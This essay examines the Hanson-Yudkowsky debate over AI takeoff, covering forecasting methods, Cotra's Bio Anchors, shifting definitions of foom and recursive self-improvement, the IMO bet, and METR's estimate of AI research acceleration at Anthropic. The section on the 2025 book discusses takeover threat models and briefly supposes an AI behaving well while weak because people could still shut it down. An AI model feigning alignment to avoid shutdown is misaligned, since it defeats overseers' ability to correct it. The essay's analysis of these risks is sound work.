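| Hanson: AI designs will converge and projects will share improvements | The history of earlier technologies | Yes | Right on convergence, disputed on sharing |
| Yudkowsky: computing power will matter little | Human evolution and brain size | No | Mostly wrong |
| Yudkowsky: capable AI will be broad | Comparing people with other animals | No | Looks right |
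| Hanson: AI needs facts that people enter by hand | Lessons from one earlier AI program | Hardly | Wrong |
| Hanson: human-level AI may take centuries | Experts' estimates of past progress | Disputed | Looks wrong |

Hanson's rule does well on the first two predictions, but Yudkowsky's success with breadth counts against it. The failure of Cyc is more a case of Hanson not following his rule than evidence against it. He relied on what Douglas Lenat had concluded from his previous program, Eurisko, and that conclusion had no record of successful predictions.

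The last row is harder to classify. Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability in 20 years. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said about 5% for reasoning by analogy, which at a constant rate would mean 400 years for the whole distance. In 2022 Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten of the letter puzzles that Mitchell had used to study analogy, and it got nine right. If extrapolating from such estimates counts as a tested method, Hanson's rule did badly here, and if it doesn't, Hanson broke the rule again. A defender of the rule could decide which methods count as tested after seeing the results, which the rule was meant to prevent.

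The audit has a similar weakness. 1a3orn judged each item by asking whose followers would have been more surprised, and Davis warns that explaining afterwards why your view was "less surprised" isn't much harder than defending the view in the first place. Several readers did judge items the opposite way from 1a3orn. The table is therefore only a rough check on Hanson's rule.

Yudkowsky objects to the rule because a pattern may hold only under the conditions in which people have observed it. He once asked Kurzweil why his chart showed computers improving at the usual rate even after they became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Chips had doubled in speed about every 18 months while human engineers worked at a constant pace. If the engineers ran on those chips, the next doubling might take 18 months, the one after that 9, then 4.5, and all the later doublings would fit within 36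 months. He didn't believe these exact figures, but he thought that faster engineers should make faster progress, and that a chart of the old trend couldn't show this.

He also gave the other side a good reply. In an imaginary dialogue, a critic says that we can count the transistors on a chip but can't measure the "difficulty" of designing one, and asks how many other invisible curves would give completely different answers. Hanson had this danger in mind. Hanson's rule is probably a good guide while people do most of the research, but an intelligence explosion would begin when they no longer do, and no theory has yet made successful predictions about that period.

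### Premises or dates?

People can grade the same forecast in opposite ways even when it gives explicit numbers. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a report, usually known as Bio Anchors, that estimated when AI would match human abilities. She made five guesses about how much computing power it would take to train such an AI, some of them based on the human brain, and took a weighted average. Then she estimated when that much computing power would be affordable, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. Her central estimate was in the 2050s.

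In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found that most of the report's premises had held up. AI had improved mainly because companies built giant data centres, and Cotra had roughly predicted how quickly their spending and the price of computing would change. But he thought her date was about twenty years too late.

The biggest error was the estimate of how quickly algorithms would improve. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, while later estimates put it at about 200%. Her main source had found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She lengthened that to about 32 months, which is equivalent to her 30% a year, because researchers can't aim at powerful AI as directly as they can at a benchmark. The later figure amounts to halving in under 8 months, so her source was too slow by a factor of about two,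 and her adjustment added another factor of two. Alexander thinks the source's figure was too slow because matching AlexNet had become an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the improvements.

An error like this has a large effect over time. Suppose computing power grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, the recent figure in Alexander's review. If algorithms improve by 30% a year, the two together take about nine years to grow a millionfold, compared with less than six if algorithms improve by 200% a year. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and that many readers would want to change her numbers.

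People who think trends in computing power are the way to forecast AI can cite Cotra's premises and call her report a success, while those who think cautious forecasters keep underestimating AI can cite the year she predicted and call it a failure. Both groups describe the report accurately, and Cotra never said whether she would rather be judged by the method or the year.

The failure isn't final either, because people don't agree that human-level AI has arrived. Alexander compares Cotra's forecast with newer ones, which mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He says that people who still expect it later tend to think today's methods won't produce it. If they are right and it arrives in 2053 through other methods, Cotra's date will have been correct even though her premises were wrong.

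## Have "foom", "slow takeoff" and "continuous" changed their meanings?

Cotra's date stayed the same while people argued about whether her forecast had succeeded. In the argument about takeoff, however, people have given "foom", "slow takeoff" and "recursive self-improvement" several definitions each since 2008, so events that refute a claim under one definition can confirm it under another.

### How long can a foom take?

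Yudkowsky's 2008 definition gave a foom only hours or weeks, but he treated that limit loosely in the comments under another of his 2008 posts, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. Hanson remarked that if a foom took two years and outsiders noticed the AI after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky didn't object to the two years, replying that they were "still talking about a local foom" and that keeping a project secure for that long was difficult but hardly unheard of. He may only have been going along with Hanson's example, but his answer suggests that he cared more about one project pulling ahead than about how long that took.

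Yudkowsky's *Hard takeoff* (2008) explains why he expected a fast takeoff but gives no figures. He thought self-improvement would either die out or run away. In the comments, he called the range in between, where people could keep up, the "human timescale keyhole". He compared it to the narrow band of temperatures in which people can live, when most of the universe is far hotter or colder. A reader named Phil objected that someone who can't make quantitative predictions can't say that a foom might take an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that we can estimate how small a target an asteroid has to hit without knowing its exact path.

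Another reader pointed out that the simplest equation for reinvested growth, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, does not restrict slow takeoff to a narrow "keyhole" of values. If *m* is 0.7 per year, capability doubles about once a year, and if *m* is 250, it doubles about once a day. *m* can also take any value in between, and the equation does not mark where slow ends and fast begins. Yudkowsky was relying on a judgment about which values are likely, so the line between fast and slow depended on who drew it.

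By 2013 he was describing the explosion only as "fast relative to human experience". Astral Codex Ten later summarized his 2008 position as a process that takes anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point. Its author had once illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. One forum participant quoted the original definition and complained that newcomers don't realize how fast people used to mean. The complaint is fair, though Yudkowsky's own remark about two years weakens the contrast.

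The meaning of "foom" has since become even looser. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the forum where much of this debate took place, says people sometimes casually call any AI takeoff "foom". Used this way, the word no longer implies speed or a single project. A textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA keeps the old timescale for "fast takeoff", giving the example of an AI that improves every day by as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.

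### When does the clock start?

In his 2014 book, Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long it would take to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff would last minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A foom lasting two years would be moderate on this scale, and one lasting two weeks would fall between his examples of fast and moderate.

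In 2018, Christiano changed the meaning of "slow", since a takeoff that was over within a decade could still count as slow under his output test. His takeoff also begins earlier than Bostrom's, because he expects AI that is still worse than people to produce the four-year doubling of output.

This makes "slow" a confusing word for what he meant. A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* noted that weak AI tools speed up AI research, so the "slow" world, which uses them, changes earlier and gets to AGI sooner than a world that waits until it can build a superintelligence.

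The same post quotes Sam Altman, who also favours a slow takeoff but uses "takeoff" to mean the time between the first AGI and its more powerful successors. Suppose world output doubles over the four years before AGI arrives, and superintelligence follows a month later. Christiano would call that takeoff slow and Altman would call it fast, even if they agreed on everything that happened.

Not every definition treats takeoff as having a length. An older LessWrong page defines it as a future point when AGI becomes considerably powerful, while the newer page describes a process that runs from some threshold, often human level, to an AI able to control the fate of civilization.

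### How many years is a jump worth?

"Continuous" describes the shape of progress rather than how long it takes, and the term is very easy to satisfy. Yudkowsky allowed in his conversations with Ngo and the gradualists that a weaker forerunner of a powerful AI will exist, but perhaps only two hours earlier. If that counts as continuous, the word rules out almost nothing.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years the old trend would have needed to get as far. If a quantity used to grow by a factor *g* each year, a sudden gain by a factor *F* is worth log *F* ÷ log *g* years. The investigation calls a jump moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years, large if it is worth at least 100, and "robust" if it clearly departs from the past trend.

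Nuclear weapons are the obvious example of a discontinuity. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that explosives went from about half the strength of TNT to about twice its strength, weight for weight, over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, a gain of about 11 doublings. At the old rate of one doubling every 500 years, that gain would have taken more than 5,000 years. If we extend the old trend as a straight line instead, it would have taken about 3 million years. The discontinuity is large either way, but in less extreme cases the choice of curve can decide whether a jump counts as a discontinuity.

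How sudden a jump looks depends on the curve it is compared with. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was about 400 years ahead of a straight-line or exponential trend. But the warships that Grace used for comparison had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. A gradualist who expects AI to accelerate could likewise call a very sudden gain "on trend", so the prediction has to specify the curve.

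Grace's team looked at 37 trends and found ten events that produced large, robust jumps and five that produced moderate, robust ones. Another 48 events departed from trends that were too unclear to make the departure remarkable. AI Impacts (2015) warns that the team picked trends it suspected of containing jumps, so the results are at most a loose upper limit on how often jumps happen. According to a comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the team first discarded weak candidates and collected data only on strong ones. About 32% of those strong candidates had a large, robust jump, which is weak evidence of how common such jumps are in technology in general.

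Some of the ten are useful for thinking about AI because the underlying technology had been improving smoothly. In 1919 two pilots flew across the Atlantic at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Planes had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't count towards the transatlantic record until one could fly the whole way. If the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had been able to cross at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. "AI research done without any people" is a similar measure. It stays at zero while AI learns to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the work, then jumps when AI can do the last part.

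The ten-year threshold also works badly for a field that moves as quickly as AI. Suppose a measure of AI performance normally triples every year. A new model ten times better than the last would be about two years ahead, too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity. A model 10,000 times better would still fall short, because ten years of tripling multiplies the measure by about 59,000. With thresholds that suit bridges and explosives, a gradualist could call almost anything in AI continuous.

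### From tasks to software

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) changed the definition again, measuring takeoff from when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it can do all of them. This makes predictions easier to check, because both endpoints are explicit and regulators can't postpone them by keeping AI out of use. People may still disagree about when AI reached 20%.

Davidson's takeoff ends about where Bostrom's begins. Davidson's estimate of around three years is therefore compatible with the view that human-level AI would become superintelligent in days. He estimated that step separately and expected it to take much less time.

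In 2025 Davidson and others concentrated on a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own algorithms quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating without any more chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, sets out the usual mathematics. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *C* the computing power available for research. The amount of AI labour is then *C* × *A*, and efficiency improves at the rate

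d*A*/d*t* = *δ* (*CA*)^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*) = *δC*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

Here *δ* is how productive each researcher is. *λ* is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. *β* is higher when ideas get harder to find more quickly. With *C* fixed, growth is faster than exponential if *λ* is greater than *β*. For example, if *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before. If *β* is 0.9 instead, each doubling takes about 15% more time.

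In the first case the doubling times add up to a finite total, so efficiency would become infinite after about eight times the length of the first doubling. Hardly anyone expects that to happen. The model is meant to describe only part of the path, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that an infinite ending is less likely than such equations suggest. It would require the time from one AI to its successor to shrink towards zero. If building a successor always takes at least a month, growth can be far faster than exponential, but efficiency never becomes infinite in a finite time.

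The same work points out that *A* measures efficiency, not intelligence. More efficient software lets the same number of chips run more researchers, so the equation describes a "labour explosion" of copies that may be no cleverer than the original. Good's explosion needed machines that design cleverer machines. A vast workforce of copies would probably look for cleverer designs and might well find them, but a software explosion would not by itself confirm a prediction of Good's explosion.

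### What counts as recursive self-improvement?

By 2026 "recursive self-improvement" covered a very wide range of cases. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term when people still do nearly all the work, when AI does all of it, and for loops that quickly fizzle out. Yudkowsky's background idea of self-improvement was already broad in 2013, and included an AI that rewrites its code, builds a better chip factory or earns money to rent more servers. Even Hanson expects something of the kind, though he thinks it will be slower and less local than Yudkowsky does.

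Such a broad term is fine for a paper meant to cover every case, but being right about it shows little, because AI was helping with AI research years before anyone claimed to have been proved right.

Naam sorts the possibilities into five types. Type 1 is AI that makes human researchers more productive, Types 2 to 4 are increasingly autonomous but still face diminishing returns, and Type 5 is a runaway loop. In September 2026, he saw real progress on the first two, no clear evidence of Type 3 and certainly none of Type 4.

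Ball has only two categories: weak recursion, where a technology helps people improve it, and strong recursion, where it builds its successor without them. Weak recursion is the historical norm. He thinks strong recursion has never happened, even among people, since we educate our children but don't design better brains for them. When evaluators reported that Anthropic's models were improving faster on well-specified tasks, he suspected that human researchers were very often the ones specifying them, working towards goals set by managers and executives.

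His question helps tell us whether people are still in charge, but it doesn't settle how fast AI will improve. A company whose executives choose the goals while AI does 99% of the research would seem to count as weak recursion under Ball's distinction, even though its progress might be accelerating wildly. So evidence against strong recursion is only partial evidence against an intelligence explosion.

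### One history, many verdicts

Applying each definition to the same hypothetical history shows how much the definitions matter. In late 2026, AI research runs at twice its former speed. A year later, AI does all AI research. By mid-2028, AI outperforms human experts at every kind of desk work. Three firms stay nearly level throughout, and world output has not doubled over any four-year period.

| Term | Verdict in mid-2028 | Reason |
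|---|---|---|
| Foom (Yudkowsky, 2008) | No | It took 18 months, and no single project pulled ahead |
| Fast, moderate or slow takeoff (Bostrom, 2014) | Moderate, if AI is now superintelligent | Six months passed after AI could replace AI researchers |
| Slow takeoff (Christiano, 2018) | Undecided | It fails if output next doubles within one year |
| Discontinuity of ten years or more (2020) | Probably not | Progress was quick but need not have jumped |
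| Takeoff (Davidson, 2023) | Finished, after 18 months or more | This assumes AI could do 20% of tasks by late 2026 |
| Takeoff (Altman, 2023) | Perhaps only just begun | His clock starts at the first AGI |
| Software intelligence explosion (2025) | Unknown | The history leaves out chips and doubling times |
| Recursive self-improvement, broad sense (2026) | Yes, from before the start | AI was already helping |
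| Strong recursion (Ball, 2026) | Yes, from late 2027 | This assumes AI chose the plans as well as carrying them out |

AI progress can speed up quite a lot without counting as discontinuous. Suppose research runs at double speed for a year and then at ten times the old speed for six months. AI then makes seven years of progress in a year and a half, which puts it five and a half years ahead of the old trend. Even if a single model delivered that whole lead, the jump would be too small for AI Impacts to count as a discontinuity.

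Christiano's test is still open in mid-2028 because the economy may take a while to react. If regulators and a shortage of robots hold growth back enough, output could still double over four years before it doubles in one, as his test requires.

This history isn't foom as Yudkowsky defined it in 2008, and if a one-year doubling follows, it isn't slow takeoff as Christiano defined it in 2018. But each side could still give a fair description of it that supports its own view. Someone on Yudkowsky's side would probably say that AI went from speeding up research to beating every expert in 18 months, before the economy had changed much, and that this is effectively foom. A gradualist would probably say that nobody saw a jump, three firms shared the lead and there was plenty of warning.

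### When is a new definition honest?

Yudkowsky had a serious argument against fixing definitions too early. He imagined early scientists asking why fire is hot. If they start by defining fire as the release of phlogiston, they build a false theory into the question. They would do better to point at the bright orange stuff coming off the sticks. Similarly, if a computer works on its own code for a week and can then invent molecular nanotechnology, a definition of "self-improvement" that excludes this is obviously wrong, however neat the proof that goes with it.

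That's good advice for finding out how something works, so changing a definition isn't suspicious in itself. Davidson had reason to replace output with tasks, because output can lag behind what AI can do. Astral Codex Ten had reason to stop calling his view "slow takeoff". Both made their changes openly, and neither change turned a failed prediction into a successful one.

When forecasts are scored, a wider claim should get less credit for coming true because it is easier to satisfy. Suppose Yudkowsky's theory gives a 60% chance to a takeoff of weeks or less and an 80% chance to one of two years or less, while a rival theory gives 5% and 40%. If takeoff takes weeks, the success of the narrow claim multiplies the odds on Yudkowsky's theory by 12. If it takes 18 months, the narrow claim fails and the odds fall to about 0.4 times their earlier value. But someone who switches to the two-year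 claim at that point will report a success and double the odds instead.

Yudkowsky's theory gives a 20% probability to a takeoff lasting between "weeks" and "two years", and the rival theory gives 35%, so a takeoff of 18 months would multiply the odds in favor of his theory by about 0.6. He could fairly cite his 2008 remark as evidence that he never held the narrow claim very firmly, and the remark carries some weight because he made it long before anyone knew the answer. But if he does, he should also give up the extra credit he would have received for predicting weeks.

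Gradualists face the same temptation. If output fails Christiano's test, they can fall back on claiming that progress was continuous, and with a ten-year threshold they will almost certainly be right. But Christiano predicted that weaker AI would transform the world first, so smooth progress on a benchmark wouldn't prove him right if that didn't happen.

Changing a definition rescues a failed claim when somebody keeps the original conclusion and the credit for it but no longer accepts the same risk of being wrong. Openly admitting a change of mind helps, but the original claim still needs to be scored as it was worded.

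### Does the case in the 2025 book need a foom?

An argument can also lose a premise without anyone redefining a word. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of their main arguments is that engineers can test their safety methods only on AIs too weak to overpower humanity, but the methods then have to work the first time on an AI that could. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in Asterisk, objected that this depends on a fast takeoff, which the book barely argues for. If AI improves step by step, work on current systems should teach people something about later ones. The philosopher Will MacAskill likewise criticized the book for relying on a sudden leap in capability.

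Defenders of the book replied that the argument doesn't need a leap. They said that however gradual progress is, there must be a first AI that could take over if it tried, and people wouldn't get the chance to learn from a mistake with that one.

The defenders are right that there would still be a first dangerous system if progress were gradual. But engineers often rely on designs they can't fully test, and they can do so when earlier tests are a good guide. The book's argument therefore also needs a reason why the last safe AI would be a bad guide to the first dangerous one. Foom provided one, because it meant an enormous difference in ability between the two and no time to study anything in between. Without foom, the argument needs a different reason. For example, an AI might behave well while it is weak because it knows that people could still shut it down, and that could happen however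 slowly it improved.

So Collier and MacAskill identified a real gap, though a fast takeoff isn't the only way to fill it. In the invented history, the three firms would have 18 months and probably several generations of models to learn from. Collier would expect the lessons from one generation to carry over to the next, while a defender of the book would expect that to stop once an AI could win. We couldn't use the length of the takeoff to tell which of them was right.

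Dropping foom from the argument is legitimate if the argument really works without it. But if the case for disaster doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, then a fast takeoff would not by itself be evidence for that case, and a slow one would not refute it.

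## What happened when the two sides tried to bet?

Both sides of a bet have to agree on the wording and the odds before anything happens. Christiano wanted to bet partly for that reason. He said he constantly saw apparent evidence for Yudkowsky's views, and more against them, and that betting would correct for his own hindsight. The two men spent part of autumn 2021 looking for a question on which they gave different odds.

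### The search for a disagreement

When Yudkowsky and Christiano talked in September 2021, OpenAI's Codex was a promising subject for a bet. Christiano expected its income to start below $10 million a year and then roughly double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He said he might bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's curve. Christiano didn't like that version, because only a big jump in value, not a failure to make money, would surprise him more than it would surprise Yudkowsky.

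They then considered ignoring stagnation, so that Christiano would win if income rose along a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if it rose in jumps. But programmers might be slow to adopt even a tool that had suddenly improved, and competing firms might earn much less than their product was worth to customers. Income could therefore rise smoothly even if the technology jumped, which would make the bet unfair to Yudkowsky.

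In the comments on the published conversation, Yudkowsky said the basic problem was that both of them forecast the near future by extending straight lines. Their forecasts end very differently but look much the same for the next few years.

Christiano thought they probably did disagree about ordinary things. He listed AI spending, breaks in trends, how far ahead DeepMind was, and whether AI profits would come from areas that had earned almost as much in recent years, and he invited Yudkowsky to pick any of them. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano write down his own forecasts for the next five years and take credit if they came true. Christiano replied that if only one of their views made predictions about the near future, that was an important asymmetry. He could accept that they agreed about the next five years, but then Yudkowsky shouldn't later cite those years as evidence for his view.

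Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a disagreement over romantic chatbots. Christiano would have been pretty surprised if these earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky suspected the chatbots would reach $1 billion before AI could drive freely on the roads, but he worried that self-driving cars might make $10 billion in some restricted niche with technology that already existed. He thought the two of them were still only describing how they pictured the future, though he considered that progress.

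### A bet nobody could collect

They did differ on economic growth. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky thought this would be hard to achieve. Christiano immediately saw the problem with betting on this, telling Yudkowsky "but you don't get to win until doom". A year of 10% growth could still come after any number of slower years, so Yudkowsky could win the bet only when the world was about to end.

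In February 2022 Christiano offered a more careful version. He gave more than a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, caused by automation rather than, say, recovery from a pandemic. Yudkowsky would win early if the end looked too close for four such years to happen first, for instance if output grew 50% in a year after growing less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that it was unsatisfying for the bet to pay out only right before the end, and on somewhat arbitrary conditions. Yudkowsky had already said that being declared right six months before the end would have "some tiny utility".

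### The terms of the Olympiad bet

They did agree on one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, and everyone above a cut-off score wins gold.

The IMO Grand Challenge was a call for an AI that could win gold, and in November 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would do so. He then noticed that the challenge's rules required the AI's makers to publish its code before the first day of the contest, which he called a foolish obstacle. In a comment, Yudkowsky (2021) restated his claim as a more than 16% chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

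In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) described a bet with Yudkowsky on whether, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad could win gold under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability at 8% and, after emailing Yudkowsky, treated Yudkowsky's as a flat 16%. They were betting for credit as forecasters.

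Christiano also gave a 4% chance to a harder feat, an AI solving the single hardest problem in one of those years. The hardest problem was defined as problem 6, or as problem 3 if either problem 6 was geometry or problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this, so the bet was only on the gold medal.

Readers disagreed about whether an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest" problem or to win gold. One thought the hardest problem would be easier, because a problem that is hard for people may be easy for a machine. Another, who had been a juror at a similar competition, thought gold was much more likely. He wrote that in 2015 a specialized program might have scored 35 points on the five easier problems without coming close to solving problem 6, which was combinatorics.

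Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained on Manifold, a prediction market with a question about the bet, how he would judge the result. He would accept a credible public announcement, with proofs in ordinary or formal language. Only complete solutions would count, and a company could not enter a hundred systems and report whichever did best. He expected companies to grade their own solutions and would accept the grading if it looked defensible.

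### Five problems out of six

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems but not the sixth. Each model scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the cut-off for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) goes through the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team.

| Problem | Field | Difficulty rating | Solved? |
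|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

Problem 6 was combinatorics, so neither of Christiano's exceptions applied and it counted as the hardest. Google's best earlier attempt, in 2024, scored 28 points and took longer than contestants are allowed, so it satisfied neither wording. The answer therefore depends on which wording one uses.

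| Wording | Result by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest can win gold | Yes |
| The technical capability exists by the end of 2025 | Yes |
| An AI solves the hardest problem | No |
| An AI wins gold and its makers published its code before the contest | No |

The last row is the rule Yudkowsky had objected to four years earlier. If the two sides had adopted it without reading it closely, he would have lost the bet even though two AIs reached the gold standard that year.

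*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) says the outcome was not "super clear cut", because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem. That describes his doubts fairly, but he had also explicitly put 8% on gold. A reader of his 2022 post later reported that the market had resolved to yes "with Paul confirming".

The mathematician Terence Tao had a different worry, that a team given extra time, helpful hints or the chance to submit only its best attempt can do far better than it would under contest rules. He therefore declined to comment on results whose methods nobody had disclosed beforehand. Christiano's rules dealt with several of these possibilities, though they relied partly on trusting the companies. The bet needed only one success. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs, while the Olympiad's own graders marked Google's and the Olympiad's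 president confirmed the score.

### What was the win worth?

Yudkowsky had given an AI a 16% chance of winning gold, and Christiano had given it 8%. Since an AI did win, Yudkowsky scores log₂(16/8), or one bit, by the likelihood ratio. If no AI had won, Christiano would have scored log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits. Christiano had worked out both figures in advance, rounding his own to an eighth of a bit.

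The score depends on which of Christiano's forecasts is used. He later said he would have given about 10% if the AI could attempt the 2025 problems at any time until the end of the year, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had said. That would make Yudkowsky's win worth about 0.7 bits. But early in the 2021 exchange, before he had looked at old problems and medal cut-offs, Christiano had put the chance below 4%. Using that forecast would give Yudkowsky at least two bits. Christiano pointed out that he raised his figure within a week without seeing any new AI progress, so the change reflected his view of how hard Olympiad problems are and had little to do with forecasting AI.

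Suppose Yudkowsky had also doubled Christiano's 4% forecast for the hardest problem and said 8%. The failure on that problem would then have earned Christiano log₂(96/92), or about 0.06 bits, so a bet on that wording would have given Yudkowsky a tiny loss instead of a clear win.

Both men thought gold was unlikely, and others made better forecasts. One reader of Christiano's post had said 30%, which beats Yudkowsky's forecast by about 0.9 bits, nearly the margin by which Yudkowsky beat Christiano. Another reported pushing the Manifold market down from 58% to 40% soon after it opened, because 58% seemed far too high. We can't conclude from this that the reader who said 30% has a better theory of takeoff.

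The bet was also unlikely to produce much evidence. If 16% was the correct probability, Yudkowsky's expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. A commenter had asked for a question on which Yudkowsky was above 50% and Christiano below it. If Yudkowsky had said 75% and Christiano 25%, the expected gain for whoever was right would have been about 0.8 bits, sixteen times as much. Yudkowsky answered, reasonably, that he rarely gave more than 75% to any non-obvious claim about the next five years. He suggested starting with a small portfolio of modest bets, but they ended up making only one.

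### What does a contest say about takeoff?

Christiano had also said in advance that a gold medal for an AI might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. The second change amounts to a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. He reasoned that a win would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit the speed of takeoff more than the gradual scaling up of models does. He expected to change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

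But the same post gives good reasons to learn little from the result. AI theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and little investment, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. Christiano and Yudkowsky were also optimistic about similar methods. When a reader objected that even one bit was too much credit, Christiano agreed that not updating much would be reasonable, since the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's. These reasons seem stronger than his case for moving the probability of hard takeoff to 50%.

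Christiano had mainly worried that a more traditional theorem prover would win gold in a year with a low cut-off, and had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems that need a fresh idea. He was right about problem 6, but language models still won gold, and OpenAI said it had done very little work specific to the Olympiad. So general methods got further than he expected, which is evidence about how soon powerful AI might arrive and how broad it might be. It is weaker evidence for foom. In 2021 Yudkowsky had suggested that the AI that ends the world might be an odd prototype away from where most of the money goes, and two of the leading AI companies reaching the same score in the same week doesn't fit that description.

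Epoch AI doubts that the result shows much even about mathematical ability. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems with a difficulty rating of 25 or lower. The sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. The models did write five complete proofs with one submission each, which is an advance in reliability. But Christiano can't blame his loss on an easy year, because his 8% estimate already allowed for the chance that one of four contests would suit a machine.

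A gradualist could answer that the gold medal fit a steady trend. One mathematician noted that it came at roughly the time when METR's chart of task lengths had AI reaching problems that take people about an hour and a half. But METR published that chart only after the two men had chosen their probabilities, so this is another smooth trend that somebody identified in hindsight.

### Hanson's billion dollars

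Hanson bet that GPT-type language models would not earn a billion dollars by 2025. This bet is easier to interpret, and he lost on any ordinary reading. At the revenue rate Collier gives for the end of 2023, OpenAI would have taken in a billion dollars in the first half of 2024.

The bet tested how soon language models would be worth paying for, and Hanson was too pessimistic. It didn't test his main disagreement with Yudkowsky, which was about whether the gains would stay within one project.

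Yudkowsky gets little credit from Hanson's loss, because his theory didn't require large revenues before AGI. He did allow for them, telling Christiano in 2021 that AI companions might be a $100 billion industry within ten years without AGI. Christiano has a better claim to credit, though a billion dollars is only about 0.001% of world output.

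## Does the measured speed-up of AI research settle the dispute?

Medals and revenue are only indirect evidence about a feedback loop in AI research. METR, which made the chart of task lengths, has since tried to measure the loop from inside a company, and its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times.

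### What METR saw and what it could publish

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team saw test scores for unreleased models and internal figures on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

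In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster.

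Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than they should for a question this important. Publishing everything might not have ended the argument, though, since METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. One reason to take the conclusion seriously is that METR's team had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. Ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power, so other inputs would have to grow a great deal to compensate.

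### From a rising score to a "speed-up"

METR's main public estimate comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Suppose the score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. Here, "speed-up" means only that the past year brought 1.9 years of progress at the old rate. The models aren't 1.9 times as capable, and the researchers aren't necessarily working 1.9 times as fast. After a year at the new rate, Anthropic would be about eleven months ahead of its old trend. AI Impacts wouldn't count this as even a moderate discontinuity, because its threshold is ten years ahead of trend.

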